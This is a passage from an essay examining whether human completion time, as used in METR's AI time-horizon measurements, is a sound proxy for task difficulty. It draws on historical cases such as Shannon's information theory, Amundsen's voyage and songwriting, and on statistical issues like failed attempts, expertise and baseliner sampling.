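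Progress in theory may not change the hours that factoring takes. Mathematicians have never proved that the number field sieve is always as fast as its formula suggests, and the best proven upper bound on any method's running time dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google published a paper in which Cogentic, its system of AI agents, sets out a proof of a bound that grows more slowly. The exponent in the old bound was √(ln N · ln ln N), while the new one has the same form as the number field sieve's but with 105 in place of (64/9)^(1/3), which is about 1.9. Because 105 is so large, the new bound is better than the old one only for numbers longer than about 18 trillion digits, ignoring the smaller terms in both, and even Scholl's number is shorter than that.

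### Persuading Vladimir Putin

The war in Ukraine has lasted almost five years despite many talks. In January 2026, three American envoys met Putin at the Kremlin for about four hours. His adviser Yuri Ushakov called the talks substantive, constructive and very frank, but said there was no hope of a lasting settlement without agreement on territory, according to 444's *Ismét Moszkvában tárgyalt Trump küldöttsége* (2026). Russia wanted the fifth of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still held, and Ukraine refused to hand it over.

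Later that year two of the envoys returned for more than three hours of talks, which Ushakov described in nearly the same words. Antena 3's *Bloomberg*, a Romanian summary of the news agency's report, cites sources who said the talks had achieved nothing. Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026) describes another Kremlin meeting, where Putin offered a short truce around one frontline town but refused to soften his territorial demands. In November, NV's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that he wasn't ready for serious talks and wanted to fight at least until the end of winter.

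The difficulty is the gap between what Putin thinks he would gain by stopping and by fighting on. Antena 3 reports that he believed his army could take the rest of Donetsk within six months. If he believes that, a fourth hour of conversation may achieve little that the third didn't.

Counting failed attempts doesn't give a sensible number of hours either, because the attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Putin's refusals probably have a common cause, so one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is open to persuasion this winter and that, if he is, each ten hours of talks has a 50% chance of persuading him. The chance of success is then 5% after ten hours, 7.5% after twenty and 8.75% after thirty, and never exceeds 10%. With these made-up numbers, no amount of talking gives the negotiators a 50% chance, so the task has no human time at 50%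 success.

More talking could even lower the chance of success, for example if Putin took it as a sign that the other side was desperate and demanded more. The chance also depends on who negotiates, since an American president's envoy can offer to lift sanctions or threaten to send weapons, which an equally skilled negotiator without a government can't do. It depends on what counts as success too, since Putin might stop sooner if Ukraine gave up everything he asked for. If no terms exist that both governments prefer to fighting, even a perfect negotiator will fail.

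METR's way of computing human times would work especially badly here. Since it leaves out failures, it would give no figure until an attempt succeeds. If the next four-hour meeting ended the war, the task would be rated at four hours, the same as a programming task that takes about half a day.

Time can measure the difficulty of some work with people. A salesperson or political canvasser who fails with one person can try the next, so over hundreds of conversations the average number of hours per success is a meaningful measure. Many ordinary negotiations also go better with more preparation. Time isn't a useful measure when success depends on one particular person's decision and that person may have no reason to change it.

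### Discovering the laws of electromagnetism

The laws of electromagnetism describe how electric charges, currents and magnets affect one another. Physicists had most of them by 1865, when James Clerk Maxwell published a set of equations that also showed light to be an electromagnetic wave. Today a physics student can learn them in a term, with perhaps a hundred hours of work.

Nobody could have set the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as a task in 1800. The task assumes that electricity and magnetism share laws, and there was little evidence of that until 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Physicists then looked for the reverse effect, a current produced by a magnet. They tended to expect a steady magnet to produce a steady current, but in 1831 Michael Faraday found that the current appears only while the magnetism is changing.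 Until then, an experimenter who detected no current could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was nearly right.

Scholl calls a problem "benchmarkable" if somebody can write a precise, automatic test for its solution. We already know what would count as a solution to such a problem, and we can often measure how close we are. Factoring is about as benchmarkable as a problem can be, because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Scholl argues that benchmarkable problems tend to be easier, all else equal, because a solution we can describe in advance is usually closer to what we already know. He allows for exceptions among the famous open problems of mathematics, and suspects that some are famous partly because they can be stated so exactly.

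It isn't clear which hours we should count for electromagnetism. Maxwell's paper came 45 years after Ørsted's compass needle experiment, but nobody worked on the problem the whole time. Adding up person-hours means deciding whether to include people who pursued theories that turned out wrong, and people who improved the battery. Before Alessandro Volta announced the battery in 1800, experimenters had no source of steady current. Human completion time is also supposed to be the time a person with the relevant skill takes, but in 1820 nobody had all of that skill, because part of it was knowing things that were still undiscovered.

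A commenter on Scholl's post similarly argued that you don't know how hard a problem is until you have solved it, and that even then the time taken may overstate the difficulty, because the solver could have missed an easier route. This limitation is tolerable for a test, since METR can pay people to finish the tasks first, but it is much worse for a forecast of when AI will make some discovery, because there is no human completion time for a discovery that no human has made.

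Recent results give Scholl's distinction some support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, among the long-standing problems for which OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-assisted proofs in 2026. For more than 160 years, mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove, so the problem was very hard even though its target was clear. Scholl wrote in 2025 that AI tends to do well on problems with a clear test, because developers can train on the test, and these proofs are what one would expect if he is right. They aren't evidence of how well AI does when nobody can describe the target. The hypothesis also can't be placed on METR's scale, because no person had proved it and so there was no human completion time to use.

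### Whether only thinking should count

One commenter on Scholl's post objected that two of his examples, shovelling and factoring, take a long time because they are repetitive, but aren't very difficult cognitively, and differ in kind from the work that scientific progress requires. On this view, completion time only needs to measure the difficulty of thinking. The commenter thought that persuading someone was a much better example of what time horizons are meant to capture. Persuasion requires you to try different approaches, build a model of the other person's mind, and revise it as you learn more. An AI that loses track of what it has tried can't do this.

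This restriction is reasonable and close to METR's own practice. METR designed its task sets to capture the skills that research and software engineering require, and those jobs involve little lifting. Its rule about independent problems also stops people from making a task harder simply by repeating it. The distinction between length and difficulty matters to anyone who writes new tasks. The LessWrong post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that it is much easier to make a problem long than to make it hard.

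The canal drops out without much loss. What thinking it involves is mostly surveying the route and deciding not to use a shovel.

The factoring example is harder to dismiss. For RSA-250, we can separate the thinking from the labour, because people wrote the software and computers did the arithmetic. That separation doesn't help with a trillion-digit number, since no computer could finish the arithmetic. Someone would have to invent a far better algorithm or work out how to build an enormous quantum computer. Nobody knows how long that would take, or whether a fast algorithm for ordinary computers exists. If we count only thinking, Scholl's second example becomes a problem of discovery, though one whose answer would be easy to check.

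Restricting the measure to thinking tasks still includes persuading Putin and discovering the laws of electromagnetism, so the problems with those examples remain. A negotiator who understood Putin perfectly might correctly conclude that nothing anyone could say this winter would persuade him to make peace. More thinking would have improved the negotiator's forecast but not the chance of peace. Someone in 1750 could have thought about magnets for decades and still lacked the steady electric current needed to see a wire move a compass needle.

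The commenter is right that ending a war and finding a new law of physics both need long, coherent effort. An AI that can't keep a plan together for more than an hour is unlikely to do either, so a long time horizon may well be necessary. But it isn't sufficient. The commenter accepted that other things matter too, such as how good an AI's first guesses are and how well it learns during a task, and called the way they interact with time "the big unknown".

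Hours therefore make most sense as a measure of difficulty for mental work with a clear goal, where success depends mainly on the person doing it and each step builds on the last. Fixing a complicated program fits this description very well, but winning over a hostile government or making a discovery nobody can specify in advance fits it poorly. Those two tasks are closer to the abilities people most want to forecast.

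## Human achievements as test cases

So many people worked towards the laws of electromagnetism that nobody can say whose hours to count. An achievement by one person, or by the crew of one small ship, ought to be easier to time. Scholl gives two such examples, Amundsen's three-year voyage and Shannon's five years on information theory. By these figures the voyage was three-fifths as hard as the theory, which sounds absurd. Part of the problem is that both durations are uncertain, since the records of each man's work support several other figures.

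### Shannon's five years

Information theory is the mathematics of how much information a message contains and how fast a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry it. Shannon published it in 1948, while working at Bell Labs. Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives no source for its figure of five years, but the figure fits Shannon's own memory. He told Price (1984) that he first modelled information as a random process in 1940 and worked out a lot of the theory between then and 1945.

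One could start counting earlier. The encyclopedia entry *Shannon, Claude Elwood* quotes a February 1939 letter in which Shannon told the engineer Vannevar Bush that he had been working "off and on" on the fundamental properties of systems for transmitting intelligence, such as telephony, radio and television. The end date is just as uncertain. Shannon had results on coding messages for noiseless channels by 1941, and in 1945 he put much of the theory into a report on cryptography, but he told Price that he had not yet been ready to write up information theory itself. Almost nine and a half years passed between the letter and the 1948 paper, and a Boston Review article credits him with "a solid decade" of solitary work.

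These are all calendar times, so they include the hours Shannon spent asleep or on other things. He did much of the work at home, alongside his job. His wartime duties included analysing the encrypted telephone system that connected the Pentagon with Churchill's War Rooms, and he proved the system unbreakable (Gleick, 2011). Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours he spent on information theory, but over five years, ten hours a week would be about 2,500 hours and 40 hours a week would be about 10,000.

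Even a perfect diary might not show how long Shannon spent on each achievement, because some of his hours on cryptography could count towards cryptography, information theory or both. Shannon told Price that he began with information theory and used cryptography to make the work look legitimate. But he also said that cryptography led him back to good aspects of information theory, and he copied part of the cryptography report into the 1948 paper word for word.

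Shannon also had a head start. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he credits two earlier Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, with the basis for a theory of communication. He had read Hartley's 1928 paper some years before 1940 and called it an important influence on his life, although it left out noise, the best way to encode a message, and most of the role of probability. Someone who first had to rediscover Hartley's ideas would presumably have needed longer.

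### Amundsen's three years

Amundsen left Oslo with six companions on 16 June 1903 in the *Gjøa*, a 47-ton sloop, and reached Nome, Alaska, on 31 August 1906. The ship was under way for about four months of those three years and two months. According to the Fram Museum's *The Gjøa Expedition (1903-1906)*, she reached a sheltered bay on King William Island in September 1903 and stayed until 13 August 1905. Four days later she completed the Northwest Passage by anchoring at Cape Colborne, the furthest east that any ship from the Bering Strait had reached. Ice then stopped her near Herschel Island on 2 September and held her for another eleven months.

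Amundsen spent two years in the bay because he also wanted to find the north magnetic pole, where a magnetised needle points straight down, and to learn whether it had moved since James Clark Ross located it in 1831. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Roald Amundsen North-West Passage expedition 1903–06* calls this his main objective. The difficulty of the passage had little to do with the length of the stay. The next strait was free of ice when the *Gjøa* arrived, and the museum thinks she could possibly have sailed through in a single season. Amundsen's plan, which the Geophysical Institute's *Explorer's magnetic measurements ring true* quotes, called for accurate observations "extending over a period of two years", so a more skilled crew would have taken just as long.

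The scientific work on Amundsen's expedition was demanding. *Roald Amundsen's contributions to our knowledge of the magnetic fields* (Egeland and Deehr, 2011) reports that the instruments ran day and night for more than a year and a half, and that the crew also made about 360 absolute measurements. *On Roald Amundsen's scientific achievements* (Blix, 2016) adds that they observed the weather three times a day. The magnetic readings showed that the magnetic pole had moved. Norwegian specialists didn't finish editing the magnetic data until 1932, so the scientific half of the expedition took 29 years if the editing is counted.

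The crew spent part of the two winters with the Netsilik Inuit, who first visited in November 1903. The crew traded needles and knives for reindeer-skin clothing and learned to build igloos. According to Canadian Geographic, Amundsen spent a lot of time studying Netsilik culture and survival skills, and brought home a large collection of clothing, tools and kayaks. He wore Inuit-style clothing on later expeditions, including the first journey to the South Pole. It's hard to say whether the hours he spent learning about furs should count toward the Northwest Passage, the South Pole, or ethnography.

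Amundsen had also trained for years before he sailed. He served as first mate on a Belgian expedition to the Antarctic from 1897 to 1899, took the *Gjøa* on a trial cruise in 1901, and spent several months in Germany learning to measure magnetism. Like Shannon, he built on other people's work. Europeans had been looking for the Northwest Passage since the 16th century. Sir John Franklin's expedition disappeared in the 1840s with all 129 men, and the search expeditions charted so much of the region that by the 1860s sailors knew of several possible routes. Amundsen read all the published accounts and used them to choose his route.

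If difficulty is intense effort, as Bradford holds, much of the difficulty of the *Gjøa*'s voyage fell in little more than a week of August 1905. The ship was sailing through shallow, mostly uncharted straits, often with barely a foot of water under its keel. The men stood watch for eighteen hours a day, and Amundsen was too nervous to eat.

### Dividing one by the other

The records give roughly these times.

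| What we count | Shannon: information theory | Amundsen: Northwest Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Main period of work | 5 years (1940–45) | 3 years 2 months (Oslo to Nome) |
| Other start or end dates | 9 years 5 months (letter to Bush to first part of the paper) | 2 years 2 months (Oslo to Cape Colborne) |
| Time spent on the task itself | Unknown, but part-time | About 4 months under way |
| Preparation | Unknown; included reading Hartley | About 4 years after the Antarctic voyage, not all full-time |
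| Waiting | Unknown | 11 months in the ice near Herschel Island |
| Labour of everyone directly involved | At most 5 person-years over the main period | About 22 person-years |
| Time since earlier work by others | 24 years (from a 1924 paper by Nyquist) | More than 300 years |

Which achievement looks harder depends on which row is compared. The *Gjøa*'s 22 person-years are more than four times Shannon's five, but the ship was under way for only 89 days between Oslo and Cape Colborne, about a fortieth of the time between Shannon's letter and his paper. Three-fifths is one of the ratios in between. Better records would not let historians agree on one correct row, because each row is useful for a different reasonable question. For example, person-years help in deciding how many men to hire, and calendar time helps in estimating when the ship will be home.

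METR's logarithmic scale would put the two achievements at nearly the same difficulty, rather than making one three-fifths as hard as the other. Going from three years to five is only about three-quarters of a doubling. With a slope of 0.6, an AI with an even chance at a three-year task would have about a 39% chance at a five-year one. Near-equal difficulty is a more reasonable conclusion than three-fifths, but the historical record doesn't support it either, because the choice of what to count can change the ratio by more than seven doublings.

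### Dylan's fifteen minutes

Completion times are hard to compare even between people who, unlike Shannon and Amundsen, did the same job. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) point out that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. They ask whether METR should average the two times, whether Dylan's songs should count for more because he wrote more of them, and where songwriting would go on the chart.

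The story comes mostly from Cohen. In an interview in Zollo's *Leonard Cohen*, he recalled having coffee with Dylan in Paris. Dylan asked how long "Hallelujah" had taken, and Cohen lied that it had taken a couple of years, when it had taken longer. Cohen then asked about Dylan's "I and I", and Dylan said it had taken fifteen minutes.

These figures were not carefully measured. *The Holy or the Broken* (Light, 2022), a history of "Hallelujah", reports that Cohen once said the song took "at least four years" and another time said at least five, with perhaps eighty verses. Far Out's *Leonard Cohen and Bob Dylan’s hilarious songwriting story* reports that his son Adam told the BBC it took seven years and that Dylan's fifteen-minute song was "Just Like a Woman".

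Suppose Cohen spent 1,000 hours on the song. The geometric mean of 1,000 hours and fifteen minutes is about 16 hours, and the ordinary average is about 500 hours. Neither is much use as an estimate of how long it takes to write a song.

Cohen's own times vary almost as much, even though the skill and the type of task were the same, so the gap between him and Dylan doesn't necessarily mean that Dylan was simply faster. Cohen told Zollo that he wrote the words of "Sisters of Mercy" in one sitting one night, though he had already worked on the melody for some time. "Suzanne" took months and "Anthem" took a decade.

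Part of the reason is that Cohen decided for himself when a song was finished. He had recorded an early version of "Closing Time" that he considered respectable and thought another singer could have performed well. But he couldn't bring himself to sing it, so he filled another notebook with new attempts. If the task had been to write a respectable country song, he would have been done before he started that notebook. The extra months reflect a higher standard that he couldn't have written down in advance.

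METR's tasks avoid this problem. One, which Marcus and Davis praise, is to write software that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones. Its instructions run to about 3,000 words, and METR lists an average human time of 23 hours 37 minutes. Some programmers may take much longer than others, but they are all trying to pass the same test.

### Single successes and repeated tasks

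The main defence of human completion time against these examples is that it is supposed to be an average over several people's attempts at a specified task, and Amundsen's voyage was one attempt at a task he partly defined himself. A single game of chess can last ten minutes or five hours, but we can still measure how long games last on average.

Historical cases are also a biased sample, since we mostly hear about attempts that succeeded. If twenty crews had each spent three years looking for the passage and only one had got through, the history books would still give the time as three years, although the total effort was sixty crew-years. Secrecy hides other cases. The statistician I. J. Good told Price that Alan Turing had brought entropy, the central measure in information theory, into British codebreaking as early as 1940, but nobody could discuss this openly until 1974. Anyone timing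 the discovery from published papers would have missed Turing's work. The Dylan and Cohen story probably survives because the contrast is so funny, which makes it a poor guide to how much songwriters usually differ.

METR's ratings have a milder form of the same bias because they leave out failed attempts. METR at least knows how many of its baseliners failed, but nobody knows how many people in 1940 were trying to build a theory of communication and gave up.

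Averaging can't give a unique achievement a definite rating, because the first success makes a second attempt easier. After 1948 an engineer could read Shannon's paper, and after 1906 a captain could follow the *Gjøa*'s route. Averaging the times of a hundred Shannons starting afresh in 1940 would avoid this problem, but nobody can run that experiment. The ratio claim fails for achievements like these because they have no definite human time. The order claim also fails for Shannon's and Amundsen's achievements, since either one can come out as longer.

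These examples don't undermine the proxy claim as long as it is limited to tasks that many people can attempt. Some songwriting tasks would qualify, though writing "Hallelujah" would not. A researcher could ask fifty professionals to write a thirty-second jingle about toothpaste, time them, and have a client accept or reject each jingle. The results might not help predict which jingles an AI could write, but researchers could test whether they do.

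Marcus and Davis have another objection that does apply to repeatable tasks. They suspect that one could assemble two equally reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would succeed half the time on both. The same AI would then have two horizons, one forty times as long as the other, even though both collections consist of simple office work. Marcus and Davis don't supply the collections, and METR already says that a horizon is specific to a particular set of tasks. But if such collections are easy to build, human time would be a weak proxy for difficulty even in ordinary, well-specified work, and averaging over tasks would not fix that.

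## Whose time is counted

A task can have exact instructions and an automatic test and still have no definite human completion time, because people's abilities differ so much. A maths student might solve a simple differential equation in two minutes, while most adults could spend an afternoon on it without solving it.

Daniel Filan suggested to David Rein on AXRP that timing only people who can do a task might compress the range of difficulty. He compared a calculus equation with a two-digit multiplication. The equation's two-minute rating is based only on people who have studied calculus.

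### Factoring out expertise

Rein argues for leaving expertise out and measuring something closer to the number of actions a task requires. By September 2025, AIs had nearly mastered GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that Rein had worked on, and could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions that hardly anyone can. Yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Ranking tasks by how few people can do them doesn't explain this, so METR times people who already have a reasonable amount of expertise.

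Filan's two tasks would probably also take about the same number of actions. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes four small multiplications and a few additions, and solving the equation takes perhaps half a dozen lines. The two may be about equally easy for an AI that learned calculus in training, so giving them the same rating could be right for predicting what AIs can do.

The equation is still the harder task by Dunkle's definition and by von Kriegstein's test of a low chance of success. Rein more or less accepts this, since he described the aim as looking at how long tasks take once we "factor out the difficulty of problems". Human time, as METR collects it, measures how much work a task involves for someone qualified to do it. That may be enough for the proxy claim, but it is a poor basis for the order claim when two tasks need very different training.

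The number of actions also depends on who is acting, and Rein conceded that this number is hard to determine. Kwa and colleagues saw GPT-4o sometimes write a program using a separate command for each line, while the newer o1-preview edited files efficiently. Experienced programmers also use shortcuts that beginners don't know.

METR doesn't manage to remove expertise completely either. Its staff reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. One of the longer tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old function that turns any file into a short code. Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, because you have to know which published attacks to adapt. Someone who had just read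 about those attacks would presumably finish much sooner than an equally good programmer who hadn't.

### Adam Smith's unequal hours

Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure value in labour. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book I, chapter 5, Adam Smith argued that labour is the real measure of what goods are worth in exchange, then admitted that hours alone don't measure labour, because hardship and ingenuity also count. He thought there may be more labour in one hour of "a trade which it cost ten years labour to learn" than in a month of ordinary work.

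The years of training could enter the calculation in at least two ways. Suppose someone trains for ten years, or about 20,000 hours, and then practises for thirty. One way is to spread the training over the career, which makes each hour of skilled work count as an hour and 20 minutes. That is far less than a month, so Smith must have thought that skilled work was worth more for other reasons as well. The other way is to add all the training to the task being measured, which makes the first hour of skilled work count as 20,001 hours.

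Filan's equation could similarly take two minutes, or 300 hours and two minutes for somebody who first needs 300 hours of lessons. The short figure is useful for hiring a mathematician and the long one for training one. For an AI, the short figure is probably the better guide, since its developers train it once and can then run as many copies as they like. This is a reason to leave training out when predicting AI success, but not to think that an hour of surgery is as difficult as an hour of stacking shelves.

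Smith didn't know of any accurate measure of hardship or ingenuity. He thought buyers and sellers make a rough allowance for both by haggling, and that this was good enough for everyday business. Wages partly reflect skill, but they also reflect demand for the work, so they don't provide a rate for converting hours of one trade into hours of another.

### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists who design tests separate speed from ability, though most exams measure a mixture of the two. In a pure speed test, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page, anyone can do each item, and the score is how many they finish before time runs out. In a pure power test, the items get harder and there is plenty of time, so the score depends on which ones a person can do.

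METR in effect gives people a speed test and AIs a power test, since it times people's successful attempts but records only whether the AIs passed. It drops people's failed attempts from the timing data. Kwa and colleagues set the AIs' computing budgets high enough that a larger budget would hardly have helped.

There are models that handle both kinds of result at once. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018) traces one approach back to Thissen in 1983, who combined the logarithms of response times with item-response theory. The best-known version is Wim van der Linden's *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2007). It uses two formulas, one for whether person j answers item i correctly and one for how long the answer takes. In a slightly simplified form they are

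log-odds of a correct answer = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

ln(Tᵢⱼ) = λᵢ − τⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The top line is the usual item-response formula, with ability θ and difficulty b. In the other line, T is the time taken, τ is the person's speed, and λ is the item's "time intensity", or how long it tends to take whoever attempts it. (Van der Linden writes β for λ, but β is already the slope in METR's formula.) e is random variation that follows a bell curve around zero. Van der Linden's version of the top line uses a slightly different curve and allows for lucky guesses.

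Each item therefore has two numbers, b and λ. Each person also has two, ability and speed, since someone can be slow and accurate or quick and careless. A further layer of the model describes how these numbers vary together. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) explains that the item parameters follow a joint normal distribution, and so do people's abilities and speeds. The correlation between difficulty and time intensity is then estimated from the results.

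On real tests, the correlation between time intensity and difficulty is usually positive but well short of perfect, and it varies between tests. Harder items often involve more steps, which take time. But a question about an obscure word is hard but quick to answer, because you either know the word or you don't, and an easy question about a long passage is slow because you have to read the passage. If the correlation were 0.5, time intensity would account for only a quarter of the variation in difficulty.

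METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty parameter b, so in van der Linden's terms it assumes a correlation of exactly 1 between time and difficulty. Ordinary tests suggest that the correlation is lower, but they may understate it. Most test items take between a few seconds and a few minutes, whereas METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, and correlations tend to be stronger over a wider range. The evidence from exams therefore supports the loose form of the order claim, that longer tasks are usually harder, but doesn't justify treating time and difficulty as the same scale.

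In the formula for time, the average of ln(T) for a task is its time intensity minus the average speed of the people who did it. Comparisons between tasks can therefore be biased when different people attempt different tasks. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its fastest baseliners, those tasks will look shorter than they should.

### Failed attempts

METR's baseliners often fail. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the very short SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. On the longer tasks, their success rate was often below 50%.

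Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the failures out. Including them would require many more attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time. They also thought that many failures were unrelated to what makes a task hard for an AI. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, while others seem to have got bored or been called away. The pay scheme added to such failures, because a contractor who got stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task.

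Dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter. In the earlier example, two baseliners finish in one hour and four hours, and METR would rate the task at two hours. If two more people each give up after three hours, the rating stays at two hours, even though their failures are evidence that the task is longer than it looked. One simple correction divides all the hours worked by the number of successes, which gives 11 ÷ 2, or 5.5 hours. This assumes that the people who gave up would eventually have finished, at the same rate as everyone else. If they didn't know enough to do the task, more hours wouldn't have helped, and 5.5 is too high.

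Rein told AXRP that it would be nice to include failures, and mentioned survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known. With this method, an attempt abandoned after three hours counts as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler took failures into account, which raised horizons by 28–47% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version.

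The doubling time hardly changes, as expected. If every task really takes 40% longer than METR thought, every AI's horizon rises by 40%, and the line on METR's logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. At one doubling every seven months, a rise of 28–47% equals about two and a half to four months of progress. The difference matters less for estimating how fast AIs are improving than for judging whether a particular AI can do a particular day's work.

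Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting the baseliners' successes and failures with the same curve they used for the AIs, which gives a time horizon for people. It was about an hour and a half, which is shorter than o3's. One would expect about eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task. METR thinks the measured horizon is artificially low because of the way it paid people, and doesn't conclude that o3 had overtaken them.

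*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that AIs should have to match baseliners' success rate on tasks of each length, rather than a fixed 50%. People succeed less often on longer tasks, so a fixed target holds AIs to a higher standard, relative to people, as the tasks get longer. On this basis the essay estimates that AIs will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027. The principle is sound, but so is METR's objection that if baseliners gave up because other tasks paid better, beating their success rate doesn't mean much.

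### Averages and estimates

The choice of average matters less. People's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean. METR says that switching to the ordinary mean would make the averages about 25% longer.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times for about 66 of its 228 tasks (29%), either because nobody attempted the task under timed conditions or because few or no people succeeded. Most of the longer tasks have no measured time, which is a problem because the longest tasks have the most influence on the time horizons of the best AIs.

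METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with measured times on tasks that have both. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts are only somewhat better, with 80% falling within a factor of about three. So a task estimated at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or thirty-two.

These errors bias the longest ratings upward, because many of the tasks with those ratings are really shorter and had slow baseliners or estimators who guessed high. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best AIs by around 30%, though the results are consistent with anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts would raise them, and multiplying the two corrections together would leave horizons about where they started.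 This is only a rough check, since both corrections are uncertain and may overlap.

### Newcomers and insiders

Even a skilled programmer is slow in an unfamiliar project. Kwa and colleagues tested this by giving a few real problems from METR's own software to the people who maintain it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

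The time these tasks take "a person" can therefore differ by up to four doublings, depending on which competent professionals are timed. METR's ordinary tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, so the gap should be smaller there, but METR still timed people who were seeing the task for the first time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

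The contractors' times were the better guide to AI performance, though with so few problems the result is suggestive at best. The simplest job for the maintainers was to add short comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so with a slope of 0.6 METR's formula would give it about an 86% chance on a five-minute task and a 32% chance on a 93-minute one. On the commenting job, o1 scored zero on all eight attempts, and the other AIs never fully succeeded either. But o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the problem that took a contractor 81 minutes.

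The contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to look up bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. The AIs knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real project. If these differences are typical, a contractor's time may predict AI success partly by accident, because the tasks where unfamiliar tools slow contractors down happen to be the ones where AIs fail to handle the context.

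The choice between insiders and newcomers may even affect the trend. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used collection of real programming problems whose time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners tried four problems estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours. In this tiny sample, the estimates were much too short for most of the easy problems and about right for the harder ones.

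Such an error makes weaker AIs look worse than they are and exaggerates progress. GPT-4 1106, an AI from 2023, had a horizon of about 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizon was longer on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AIs from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates could be part of the reason.

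### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin thinks METR's baseliners are too few and too alike to represent software engineers, let alone people in general. The HCAST team recruited 140 of them, mainly through the professional contacts of METR's employees. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin calculates that the original time horizons are based on about three successful attempts per HCAST task, often by the same few people.

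The small number of attempts per task is the lesser problem. If individual attempts vary as much as METR estimates, averaging three independent attempts would put 80% of ratings within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. That is imprecise but tolerable on a scale where the longest tasks take thousands of times as long as the shortest.

Averaging three people's times doesn't help if all three are unusually fast, as friends of METR's staff might well be. ErnestScribbler calculates that a shared error as large as the usual differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, this would mean a range of about 2 to 11 hours. Witkin is therefore right that the hours on METR's chart aren't an average engineer's, though METR doesn't claim they are. It says top engineers, such as those at AI companies,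 would be faster than its baseliners.

A shared error would not change the doubling time, for the same reason that counting failures doesn't. The doubling time would change if baseliners' speed varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler says this could happen if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, with a steady change in between, correcting the error would add one doubling and shorten the doubling time by only about 7%. But a mistake confined to the longest tasks would matter more for recent AIs. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that, since most of those tasks lack measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

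Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Baseliners got $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. Those who succeeded got half their hourly rate for each hour of the task's average time, and the fastest got the full rate on top. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $80 an hour would get $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being fastest. An extra hour of stalling would earn $80 but could lose the $320, so it would pay only for someone with little hope of being fastest. METR also recorded baseliners' screens and audio, which would make obvious stalling risky. The pressure to guess or give up early, which Kwa and colleagues describe, seems more serious. It would produce extra failures rather than slow successes, and METR leaves failures out.

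### Tasks that nobody has finished

If every attempt at a task fails, METR's rule gives no human time, and neither does the simple correction from earlier. If four people each give up after ten hours, the correction would divide forty hours by zero successes. Their failures show that the task probably takes more than ten hours, but it might take twelve hours or twelve hundred, or be impossible.

In such cases a METR researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. Kwa and colleagues made sure that somebody had completed every task in the original suite at least once. Often that person was a staff member or worked under looser conditions, so the attempt didn't count as an official time, but the researchers could still base their estimates on how long it took and on the times for similar tasks.

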